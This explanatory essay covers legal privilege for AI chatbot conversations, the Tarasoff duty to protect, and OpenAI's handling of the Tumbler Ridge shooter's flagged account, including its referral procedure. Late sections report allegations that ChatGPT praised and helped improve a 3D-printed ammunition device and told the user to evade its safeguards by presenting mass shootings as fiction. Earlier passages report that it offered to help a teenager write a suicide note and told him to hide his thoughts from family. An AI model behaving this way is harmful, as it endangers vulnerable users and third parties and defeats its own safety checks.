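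On 10 February, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan ruled in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that a plaintiff's AI materials were protected. The plaintiff had no lawyer and had used AI tools to prepare the case. Patti applied the work-product doctrine, which keeps the other side from obtaining material someone prepares for a lawsuit. According to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*, he warned that if uploading information to an AI platform forfeited this protection, almost nobody who drafts with modern software would have any. AI programs, he wrote, "are tools, not persons", and he therefore found that the plaintiff had not disclosed the material to anyone by using them. Rakoff also treated the program as something other than a person, but concluded that Heppner had not confided in anyone the law protects.

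Two state courts followed Patti's approach in June. Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court read a litigant's ChatGPT conversations in private and ruled that they could qualify as work product even though the litigant was not a lawyer, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The next day Justice Rhonda Fischer in New York blocked subpoenas to an AI provider for a self-represented defendant's prompts, uploads and replies, according to National Law Review's *New York Court Recognizes Work-Product Protection for AI Prompts and Outputs* (2026). The law firm Jones Walker reads the decision as holding that using an AI tool does not by itself give up confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with Rakoff's view.

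These rulings give little protection to people who confess. Suppose the man who stole from his brother tells ChatGPT about it because he can't sleep. He is not preparing for a lawsuit, so the work-product doctrine does not cover the conversation. If his brother later sues and he asks ChatGPT how to respond, that chat is more likely to be protected than the confession.

### Admissions of past crimes and the order to keep deleted chats

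Even without a privilege, a therapist's evidence would often be incomplete. Notes are summaries, and therapists forget details or, as Beyer may have done, claim to forget them to avoid answering. A stored chat contains the user's exact words and usually the time they were written. Investigators can take it from a phone or computer without approaching the AI company, even though the model itself keeps no memory of the conversation.

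In an American criminal trial, prosecutors can generally use a defendant's own earlier statements against him. The constitutional right to silence protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves, and a user who chose to type an admission was not forced. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found chat histories already in use in 12 legal cases. That is a small number compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots, but it includes only the cases that reporters found. The newspaper described chatbots as "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data" (quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court*, 2026). Police and opponents in civil suits may seek that data.

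A written admission can also mislead a court. A grieving son may type "I killed my mother" to a chatbot when he means that he chose the wrong hospital. A therapist who heard this could explain, with his permission, that he blames himself for a death he did not cause. A chatbot cannot testify about what he meant, and to explain it himself, he may have to face cross-examination after giving up his right not to testify.

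Deleting a chat may not erase it if a court has already ordered the company to keep it. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have erased, including ones users had deleted. The order came in copyright litigation that The New York Times and others had brought against the company. The newspapers wanted to know whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles and were not looking for users' confessions. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but for several months the company could not keep its usual promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days.

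Psychotherapy records sit in thousands of separate offices, so no judge could have ordered them all preserved by addressing one defendant. A single company holds the chats of a large part of the public, so an order in a dispute between businesses can affect people who know nothing about it and may have little standing to object. In a January 2026 passage that Rakoff quoted, another judge in the OpenAI litigation saw no substantial privacy interest in conversations that users had "voluntarily disclosed" to ChatGPT and that OpenAI kept in the normal course of business.

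### Wigmore's four conditions for a privilege

Whether the law ought to protect such conversations is a separate matter. John Henry Wigmore, the American evidence scholar whose treatise the *Jaffee* majority quoted, proposed four conditions that a kind of communication should meet before courts give it a privilege:

- The people involved communicate in the confidence that what they say will stay secret.
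- Their relation cannot work properly without that secrecy.
- The community believes that the relation deserves active support.
- Disclosure would harm the relation more than it would help the court to decide correctly.

Wigmore required all four conditions for a privilege. A patient's conversations with a psychotherapist meet them if one accepts the majority's reasoning in *Jaffee*, but conversations with an AI assistant meet them less well.

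**Confidence in secrecy.** Many users expect secrecy, including the seven interviewees who thought that American health-privacy law covered their chats. The companies' terms contradict that expectation. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had agreed to terms under which her prompts "may be disclosed to third parties". Two other users allege in a proposed class action that OpenAI misled them, and that outside contractors review millions of conversations without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). If a mistaken belief in secrecy were enough, the law would give more protection to users who had not read the terms than to those who had. But this is the easiest condition to fix, since a company could promise secrecy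 and build its product to provide it.

**The need for secrecy.** In his Jaffee dissent, Scalia asked how psychotherapy had thrived before it had a privilege. The question applies even more strongly to chatbots, since ChatGPT acquired hundreds of millions of weekly users without one, and many of them confide in it. Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, concludes that nobody has shown a privilege to be necessary, and that any gain in candour is speculative. He is right on present evidence, but he leaves out how little users know about the law. If people confide because they wrongly think their chats are protected, their candour doesn't show that they would confide if they knew the truth. Researchers could test this by telling some users plainly that courts can obtain their chats, and measuring how much less they disclose than users who were not told.

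**Public support for the relation.** The Supreme Court extended its privilege to social workers partly because their clients often could not afford a psychiatrist. About half of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed gave cost or access as a reason for using a chatbot, so the argument applies to chatbots to some extent. It is less clear which relation the public would be supporting, because a person can use the same assistant to talk about their fears at night and to write recipes and marketing copy, sometimes in the same conversation. Stevens was also impressed that the states unanimously recognized a psychotherapist privilege, and there is no such unanimity for chatbots.

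**Lost evidence.** Stevens argued that a privilege for therapy would deprive courts of little evidence, because without it patients would not make the admissions in the first place. Users of AI assistants make admissions without a privilege, and the company keeps a transcript. A privilege would therefore withhold a great deal of evidence that now exists, some of which might clear an innocent person. If users learned that they have no privilege and stopped writing admissions, a privilege would withhold less evidence, and Stevens's argument would begin to support one.

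Assistants currently fall short of Wigmore's conditions mainly because the need for secrecy is unproven and the loss of evidence would be large. The conditions don't require the listener to be human or licensed. Robbins does require a human listener. He holds that every recognised privilege involves a trusting human relationship and a recipient with an enforceable duty of confidentiality, and that the law protects such relationships, not the functions they serve. He observes that a calculator does some of an accountant's work, but nobody proposes a calculator privilege. A legislature could place an enforceable duty on the company, but it could not supply the human relationship. One may doubt whether that should be decisive, since judges developed these rules when the only possible listeners were human.

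### The case for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an "AI privilege" in 2025, while his company was fighting the preservation order. He thought talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor.

The proposal is most persuasive for people who have no professional to talk to. Suppose a woman has driven home drunk, scraped a parked car and told no one. If she could pay a therapist, she could describe that night while discussing her drinking, and a court normally couldn't demand the conversation. She can't, so she tells an assistant, and the car's owner may be able to obtain the conversation. The *Jaffee* majority refused to give the clients of "costly psychotherapists" better protection than those of social workers. An advocate of AI privilege can argue that the law now makes a similar distinction, protecting this woman less because she is poor.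 If she leaves out the accident to be safe, the assistant may miss how serious her drinking has become.

Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona legislator and lawyer, made a similar argument for a bill he sponsored. He told a committee that people who want the best medical treatment or legal advice must be able to lay out all the facts, "including things that they might have done wrong" (Sievers, 2026, *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace*). The one-sentence operative text of the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) makes a person's communication with an AI privileged if the person would have had a privilege when seeking the same advice from a human professional.

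The Arizona House passed H.B. 2410 by 53 votes to 4 on 23 February 2026. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026), the state's existing privileges cover lawyers, doctors, clergy who hear confessions, and behavioural health professionals, though the behavioural health privilege has an exception for clear and imminent danger. A Senate committee held the bill in March, and it died on 14 June (BillTrack50, 2026).

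The bill would have required a judge to imagine which professional the user might have talked to instead of a chatbot. When the man tells ChatGPT that he robbed his brother and feels terrible, he might be looking for a lawyer, a therapist, a priest or a friend, and conversations with friends are not privileged. Kolodin wanted courts to work out the details case by case, as they usually do with privileges. Until they had done so, users could not have predicted which of their chats were privileged, and the *Jaffee* majority thought an unpredictable privilege was little better than no privilege.

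### Who else a privilege would protect

Robbins's most serious objection is that a privilege would mainly protect AI companies. Courts and regulators need to see conversations to judge whether a product harmed somebody. Sievers mentions that ChatGPT offered to help a 16-year-old boy write a suicide note and advised him not to tell his family about his thoughts. If OpenAI could claim a privilege over such a conversation, it could hide evidence of its product's failure.

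A legislature could reduce this danger by giving the privilege to the user alone and, after the user's death, to their family or executor, who could then release the chats. That would not help people whom a user has harmed. Suppose an assistant encourages a man's delusion that his neighbour is spying on him, and he attacks her. She wants to sue the company, but he has good reason to keep the conversation secret, which would benefit the company. *Jaffee* had a similar side effect on a smaller scale, because the village was also a defendant and Redmond's privilege kept the notes of the village's own social worker from the jury.

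Professional accountability makes this loss of evidence easier to accept in therapy. A licensing board can investigate a therapist who gives dangerous advice and revoke her licence, even if a court never sees her notes. No individual is accountable in that way for an assistant's reply. The people who trained the model did not hear the disclosure, and the model has no licence to lose. With a broad privilege, the public would lose one of its few means of finding out what the assistant wrote and would not have professional discipline to make up for it.

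Robbins adds that litigants could pass embarrassing documents through an assistant and then claim that the result was privileged. He also compares chats with diaries, which can contain the same confessions but which American courts do not treat as privileged merely because they are private. A defender of AI privilege can reply that an assistant, unlike a diary, responds, and that people confide in it to get help. That argument works for people seeking treatment or legal advice, but not for everyone who wants to unburden themselves.

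Robbins would rather have legislatures regulate how companies handle sensitive chats. He proposes short default retention, training on sensitive conversations only if the user opts in, and penalties for companies that falsely call their products confidential. Judges would decide what a court may see, and could read a chat privately first or black out irrelevant parts. This would have spared most users a lot of exposure without hiding the company's conduct. It would not give the woman who scraped the car the certainty that *Jaffee* gives a patient, because a judge could still decide that the car's owner needed her admission.

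eWeek's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Mary Gay Scanlon proposed extending a health-data bill to sensitive information that companies collect through AI services. Even if a company were banned from selling a user's disclosures, a court could still order it to produce them.

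## The Tarasoff case and the therapist's duty to protect

Privilege governs what a court may demand from a listener, usually after the harm has happened. When a patient talks about killing someone, a therapist has to decide whether to tell anybody before any harm occurs. Most American states now limit her discretion by imposing a duty to protect, which requires her to take reasonable steps to protect a person her patient threatens. The duty, which many people still call the duty to warn, goes back to a killing in Berkeley, California, in 1969.

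### What Poddar said and who heard about it

Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, courted Tatiana Tarasoff without success and then sought help for depression, as Edwards recounts in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011). The details of what followed come from the California Supreme Court's decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), where the judges took them from her parents' allegations, which had not yet been tested at trial.

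Poddar was a voluntary outpatient of Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university's hospital. On 20 August 1969 he told Moore that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that she was Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation. Moore told two campus police officers, then wrote to their chief asking for help in having Poddar confined.

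Officers took Poddar into custody, thought he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Harvey Powelson, the director of psychiatry at the hospital, then asked the police to return Moore's letter. He told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's therapy notes, and to make no further attempt to confine Poddar.

Nobody told Tarasoff or her parents about the threat. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home. On 27 October, shortly after she returned, Poddar went to her house and killed her. Moore had already broken Poddar's confidence by going to the police, so secrecy does not explain why nobody warned her.

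### The rulings of 1974 and 1976

Tarasoff's parents sued the university, the therapists and the police. But American law generally does not require people to stop others from doing harm or to warn the likely victim. A bartender who had heard Poddar's plan, for example, would have had no duty to do either. Courts make an exception for someone who has a "special relationship" with either the dangerous person or the victim. The California Supreme Court decided that a therapist's relationship with a patient was enough, even though Tarasoff had never been a patient. It compared the therapist to a doctor who must warn a patient's family about a contagious disease.

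The California Supreme Court first held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974) that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a warning is essential must give it. The court added that the "bungled attempt" to confine Poddar might have put him off further therapy and so made him more dangerous. In 1976, after rehearing the case, it replaced the duty to warn with a duty to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, the therapist might have to warn the victim, notify the police or take other steps.

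A therapist can satisfy a duty to warn with a telephone call, even if the call makes no one safer. If she never calls, she breaches the duty even if she deals with the danger in another way. Under the 1976 rule, she may not need to tell a patient's wife about his threat if he agrees to enter hospital that afternoon, but a warning may not be enough if he stays at home and his wife has nowhere else to go. This rule is better suited to protecting the person threatened, but it leaves the therapist less certain about when she has met her duty.

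The parents could now pursue a claim against the therapists for failing to warn, but not for failing to confine Poddar, because California law gave public employees immunity for that decision. The police officers who had held and released Poddar were not liable, since the court found that they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff.

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies had argued that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and are wrong more often than right. Justice Tobriner replied for the majority that therapists need only exercise the ordinary skill of their profession, and that a wrong prediction does not prove negligence. He considered unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that other warnings might save. In this case, Moore and his colleagues had correctly predicted violence.

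The therapists also argued that patients would stop speaking freely. Tobriner accepted that confidentiality matters, but wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". He did not want therapists to report every threat, because patients often voice violent wishes in therapy and rarely carry them out. He said a therapist should disclose only what is necessary to avert the danger, and discreetly.

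Justice Mosk agreed that the suit could proceed, but only because the therapists had actually foreseen the killing. He objected to making therapists liable for failing to foresee violence that other therapists would have foreseen. He argued that if psychiatric predictions are inherently unreliable, there is no professional standard for a therapist to fall below.

The 1976 rule is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning in *Jaffee*, twenty years later, that patients must know before they speak whether a conversation will stay private. A patient cannot predict how dangerous his therapist will think he is. Legislatures can reduce this uncertainty by defining more exactly what triggers the duty.

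### California, Washington and Canada

Later law has mostly depended on four questions: whether there was a special relationship, whether the patient made a serious threat of physical violence, whether the victim was identifiable, and whether the therapist took reasonable steps. Jurisdictions weigh these differently. By Edwards's count, eleven American states permit but do not require therapists to warn.

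California's legislature narrowed the duty that the state's Supreme Court had created. Under section 43.92 of the Civil Code (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*), a psychotherapist is liable only if the patient has communicated to her a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. She fulfills the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. This largely resolves Mosk's objection, because the duty now depends on what the patient tells the therapist rather than on what she should have predicted.

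An appeals court decided in *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004) that the therapist need not hear the threat directly from the patient. According to *Back to the Past in California*, the legislature did not intend warning to be the only way to discharge the duty. A 2012 amendment renamed the "duty to warn and protect" a "duty to protect" without changing its substance (California Board of Psychology, *SB 1134 (Yee)*). CAMFT's *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence* explains that California therapists have a separate duty to give the police the patient's identity within 24 hours of such a threat.

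Washington's Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in 2016. Jan DeMeerleer had been an outpatient of Howard Ashby, a psychiatrist in Spokane, for nearly nine years. In July 2010, just after his fiancée, Rebecca Schiering, left him for good, he killed her and her nine-year-old son, tried to kill another of her sons, and then killed himself. He had told Ashby about suicidal and homicidal thoughts over the years but had never named Schiering or her children as targets, so under California's statute Schiering's family would probably have had no case.

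In the Washington Supreme Court's *Volk v. DeMeerleer*, the majority held that Ashby owed a duty of reasonable care to anyone his patient might foreseeably endanger, and left a jury to decide whether he could have foreseen this attack. Friends and relatives who saw DeMeerleer in the days before it had noticed nothing alarming, but Ashby knew far more about DeMeerleer's past. DeMeerleer had fantasised about revenge after a divorce in 2003. In 2005 he had taken two loaded guns to the place where someone had vandalised his truck, and waited for the culprits to return. At their last appointment, three months before the killings, Ashby noted an unstable mood and intrusive suicidal thoughts, judged them "not a real clinical problem", and continued the medication.

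The family's expert, a forensic psychiatrist, said Ashby should have asked more about the suicidal thoughts, because suicidal patients often reveal homicidal thoughts when asked. He also thought Ashby should have arranged follow-up appointments. His argument depended on the pattern across several years, which a listener with no memory of earlier conversations could not have seen.

Ashby argued that he had no real control over an outpatient. The majority answered that a psychiatrist can do a good deal without confining anyone, and that the duty rests on a relationship that is "definite, established, and continuing". Whether an AI company has such a relationship with its users is a separate question. Physicians Insurance's *Guidance on New Duty to Warn or Protect Standards* (2017), written with the state's hospital and medical associations, warned members that the duty now extended to "foreseeable"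 victims and that it was unclear which health professions the duty covered.

In the Canadian case, the psychiatrist wanted to disclose what he had heard but needed permission. Prosecutors in Vancouver had charged a man, whom the courts called Jones, with sexually assaulting a prostitute. According to Renke's *Secrets and Lives*, his lawyer sent him to the psychiatrist, "Dr. Smith", to help prepare the defence, and told him that privilege covered whatever he said. In a ninety-minute interview in July 1997, Jones said he had meant to kill the woman as a "trial run" to see whether he could live with having done it, and that he planned to kill others.

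Smith told the lawyer the next day that Jones would more likely than not act on his fantasies unless he received treatment. In November Smith learned that the sentencing judge would not be told this, and he asked a court to let him disclose it. The first judge ordered him to tell the police and the prosecution. An appeals court changed the order so that it allowed Smith to disclose the information but did not require it, on the technical ground that in this kind of proceeding a court could declare his rights but not impose duties on him.

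In *Jones v. Smith* (1999), which lawyers usually cite as *Smith v. Jones*, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the psychiatrist's permission to disclose by six votes to three. Under its test, disclosure is allowed when an identifiable person or group faces a clear, serious and imminent danger of death or grave bodily harm. Prostitutes in one district of Vancouver counted as a group. All nine judges thought the authorities should have some warning, but the three dissenters would have released only the psychiatrist's opinion and withheld Jones's own words, which amounted to a confession. Renke thinks the decision was right in principle but criticises it for offering little practical guidance.

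Suppose a patient tells his therapist that he is so angry he could hurt somebody, but names no one and describes no plan. In California, she would almost certainly not be liable for keeping this confidential. In Washington, if he later attacked a colleague, a jury might ask why she had not questioned him or seen him again sooner. In Canada, the vagueness of the danger would count against disclosure.

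### How well clinicians predict violence

The professional bodies' claim about prediction can be partly tested. For *The accuracy of predictions of violence to others*, Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993) recruited patients at the emergency department of an urban American psychiatric hospital. They matched 357 patients whom clinicians had judged likely to be violent with patients of the same age, race, sex and admission status who had not raised that concern. For six months they interviewed the patients and people who knew them well, and checked official records. They counted an incident as violent if the patient laid hands on another person or threatened someone with a weapon.

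Of the patients whom clinicians expected to be violent, 53% were, so nearly half of the clinicians' warnings would have been false alarms. Of the comparison patients, who had not worried the clinicians, 36% were violent. The predictions were better than chance overall, but not for female patients. These figures may understate the clinicians' skill, because a clinician who expects violence may give treatment that prevents it.

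Predicting a killing is much harder than this, because killings are much rarer. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 patients will kill someone, and their therapists, who are far better at prediction than any real ones, recognise 90% of the future killers and wrongly suspect only 10% of everybody else. They would suspect 90 future killers and 9,990 harmless people, so fewer than one in a hundred of their warnings would concern a real killer. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones lead to a similar conclusion.

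This gives California's statute an advantage. Patients who have stated a threat against a particular person are a much smaller and more dangerous group than patients who seem worrying. But a therapist who waits for such a threat will miss people like DeMeerleer, who never stated one. The Washington majority replied that the duty requires careful assessment, not correct prediction, and that the state already relies on such assessments when it commits people to hospital against their will. That is fair, but a jury that knows two people died may find it hard to judge an assessment as it looked three months earlier.

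### Effects on therapy and on homicide

Edwards (2014), an economist, concluded in *Doing Their Duty* that the duty leads to more deaths, although the 1976 majority had assumed it would save lives. Because states adopted different rules at different times, he could compare each state's homicide rate before and after its law changed, while allowing for national trends and for influences such as unemployment, alcohol taxes and police spending. His main data were homicides recorded on death certificates from 1981 to 2003. He found that laws making warnings mandatory raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%.

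He suggests this could happen because patients who know about the duty may hide their violent thoughts or avoid therapy, or because therapists who fear liability may turn dangerous patients away. His data cannot show whether any of these happens, because they contain no information about anyone's treatment.

There are reasons to doubt that the laws caused the rise. States did not adopt them at random, and many did so in the 1980s, when crack cocaine was driving up killings in some cities much more than in others. Edwards tried to account for this, but he had to combine two imperfect measures, drug-related deaths for the earlier years and federal cocaine arrests for the later ones. He also found no sign that the laws affected crimes they should not affect, such as car theft and robbery. This is evidence against a general rise in crime as the explanation, but weaker evidence against something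 that raised killings in particular. His design also uses states that adopted the rule early as a comparison for those that adopted it late, which can distort the estimate if the law's effect grows or fades over time. The estimate has also changed between versions of the study. *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (Behar, 2010) gives 9% as the headline figure for a January 2010 draft.

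The effect is also surprisingly large. Edwards cites research from the United Kingdom that attributes about 10% of homicides to people with recent contact with mental health services. If the American share is similar, a 5% rise in all homicides would require killings by such people to increase by half. That increase could be smaller if many of the additional killers had avoided therapy because of the law, but the effect would still be large for a rule many patients have probably never heard of. His study is a good reason not to assume that the duty saves lives, but it is too weak to establish that the duty causes deaths.

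Surveys of therapists give conflicting evidence about the effects of *Tarasoff*. In one from 1978 that Edwards cites, 25% of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts, and in another from 1993, 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. Edwards warns that therapists may exaggerate the harm because they want to be rid of the liability. He also cites a 1980 report by Givelber and colleagues that psychologists had become 30% more likely to commit patients to hospital involuntarily. But the Washington judges quoted a 1984 article by the same team as concluding that *Tarasoff* had neither increased such commitments nor discouraged therapists from treating dangerous patients.

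The judges also relied on research which found that warning somebody had "a minimal or positive effect" on the therapist's relationship with the patient. This is encouraging, but the research concerns people who were already in treatment and had already made a threat, so it can't show how many others never sought treatment.

*Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* (1998) examined cases in which a patient's threat had led to a notification. Most of the threats were against family members. Of the patients, 51% had an arrest record, 14% were arrested afterwards, and 52% were civilly committed to a hospital. Clinicians rarely fulfilled the duty in the way the statute specified. We can't tell from these figures how many attacks the notifications prevented, because nobody knows what the patients would have done without them.

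### How therapists handle a threat

Many therapists explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, aloud and in a form that the patient signs. A therapist might say that she will keep what the patient tells her confidential unless she believes he is going to seriously hurt someone. He can then decide what to say with some idea of the consequences. Without this warning, he learns about the exception only when she acts on it.

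The warning may also silence the patients whose admissions matter most. Jones's lawyer had told him that his interview with the psychiatrist was privileged, and he was "disarmingly candid." Had he known what might follow, he might have said nothing about further killings, and nobody could have acted. But a profession cannot keep drawing out such admissions with a promise of confidentiality it intends to break. Once patients learned that the promise was false, it would stop working, and they would have less reason to believe anything else their therapists told them.

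When a patient says something violent, the therapist usually starts by asking more. If he says "I could kill my brother-in-law", she needs to find out whether he means it, whether he has a plan or a weapon, whether he has hurt anyone before, and what has stopped him so far. Often the answers show that he is furious but doesn't intend to do anything. If they don't, she knows enough to choose a response. A patient who is a danger to others may also be a danger to himself, as DeMeerleer was, so she should ask about suicide too.

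She can then ask him to leave his gun with a relative, to let her telephone his wife while he is in the room, or to enter hospital voluntarily. DeMeerleer's family removed the guns from his home after the incident with the truck in 2005. Measures like these can reduce the danger without breaching confidence, because the patient agrees to them or his family already knows. Since so many threats are against relatives, the therapist can often help directly with a family quarrel. Other courts have suggested seeing the patient more often, checking that he takes his medication, and telling him plainly that he faces involuntary hospital treatment if he stops.

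If the patient refuses and the danger is serious, the therapist has to act without his consent and should choose the least intrusive step likely to work. The brother-in-law needs to know who has threatened him and how soon the danger might come, but not about the patient's childhood or drinking. Where state law requires a report to the police, as California's does, she has less choice about whom to tell but can still limit how much she passes on.

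A therapist who reports a patient's threat to the police is still responsible for the patient. Officers may speak to him briefly, find him calm and let him go, as they did with Poddar, and he may come home angry with the therapist, the one person he had told. She should try to keep him in treatment and check whether anyone has contacted the person he threatened.

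## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and police referrals by AI companies

A therapist who hears a threat can ask the patient what he meant before deciding whom to tell, but an AI company has to decide from a stored chat, usually without speaking to the user. A company makes a police referral when it notifies the police without a request from them. Jesse Van Rootselaar, a ChatGPT user from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had considered referring her to the police in June 2025 and decided against it.

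### The banned account and the shooting

Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, The Decoder reports, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's abuse detection flagged her account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations. The Next Web (2026) reports that some recommended contacting the Canadian police, but OpenAI's leaders decided not to. OpenAI banned the account.

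OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed much of this in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, two days after a meeting with him and other ministers (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that an automated system had detected the account, that human reviewers had considered a police referral as well as a ban, and that OpenAI had chosen only the ban. She explained that "we did not identify credible and imminent planning" in what the company could see at the time. She did not mention any disagreement among the staff.

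A spokesperson described OpenAI's threshold for referring users to police as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to The Decoder. This resembles the test that the Supreme Court of Canada set in 1999, in the case of a psychiatrist who wanted to reveal what a man had told him under lawyer-client privilege. OpenAI was not bound by that privilege, so it could have justified a referral on weaker grounds. The better reason for a high threshold is that a mistaken referral can harm the user and perhaps make other people less willing to write about violent thoughts.

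After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but according to O'Leary the company found this account only after the police had released Van Rootselaar's name. It then gave the account to the police.

A ban is an odd response to someone who may be dangerous. Therapists try to keep such a patient in treatment, partly so that they can notice if he gets worse. OpenAI's ban closed the account its reviewers had been reading, and the company alerted nobody who could monitor the user. The ban made sense as a way to stop her from using the product for violence, but it did not stop her.

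On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. The Next Web reported that 27 people were injured.

In her letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible and would now report the account it had banned in June. She dated the work on these criteria to "several months ago", so it probably began before the shooting. If so, OpenAI might have caught this case by applying the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence. Such a search would cover far fewer people than the search for new threats, and reviewers have already decided that those people should be banned.

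In a letter dated 23 April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Fortune, 2026).

### The lawsuits

Families of seven people whom Van Rootselaar killed or injured sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. They accused the company of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. OpenAI answered that it had a "zero tolerance" policy for using its tools to assist violence and had already strengthened its safeguards, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). On 2 September, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed 30 more complaints in federal court in San Francisco.

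*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) sets out the main factual dispute. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the department responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision, and denied that public relations had played any part. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him.

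Nobody disputes that OpenAI flagged the account, had people review it, banned it and did not call the police. It remains unclear how dangerous the reviewers thought Van Rootselaar was and who made the final decision. If the plaintiffs are right, better detection would not have helped, because the staff responsible for assessing threats had already judged this one correctly.

Eby blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province later sued too. OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California.

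On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. One of their two main arguments is that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). This may help OpenAI against claims about what ChatGPT wrote to Van Rootselaar, but it is less relevant to the claim that employees should have called the police.

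OpenAI's other argument is that it had no duty to warn anyone. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had invoked the therapist's duty to protect, saying that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's lawyers answered that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. OpenAI has also denied a duty to warn in a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

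OpenAI is right that it has no licence, but it may still have a duty to act on a threat. In *Tarasoff* the duty came from the therapist's special relationship with the patient, and a court could decide that a company has a comparable relationship with a user whose chats its staff have read. The *Tarasoff* court also ruled that the campus police who had released Poddar were not liable, which is a better precedent for OpenAI. Under that reasoning, knowing about a threat doesn't create a duty to act on it.

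The public may soon be able to judge some of this evidence. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's chat logs on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had wanted them sealed, relying partly on the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts what email and similar providers may disclose about their customers' messages. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, the act will not limit what AI companies volunteer to the police, and users will depend more on the companies' own policies.

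The magazine Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, had already reported on some of the leaked conversations. It said ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar made with a 3D printer, advised her on improving it, and told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. If these reports are accurate, OpenAI's position is worse than that of a therapist who kept quiet, because a therapist who helped a patient with a weapon would be liable even if she had no duty to warn.

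### OpenAI's procedure and its new threshold

OpenAI published its procedure on 28 April 2026, while the first families were preparing to sue. As OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes it, a case passes through these stages:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories, as well as blocklists and AI models that reason about a conversation.
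2. Trained staff read a flagged conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, investigators assess the overall risk using "structured criteria", which OpenAI has not published.
4. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

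The second stage serves a similar purpose to a therapist's follow-up questions. A reviewer who sees "I'm going to kill him" can check whether the previous forty messages were about a screenplay. But she can only read what the user has already written, and can't ask him, for example, whether he owns a gun.

OpenAI's threshold still requires an imminent and credible risk, but a case may now meet it even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date. The old approach favoured users who kept those details to themselves. Reviewers must now infer a plan that the user hasn't stated, which is much closer to predicting violence than to recognising a threat.

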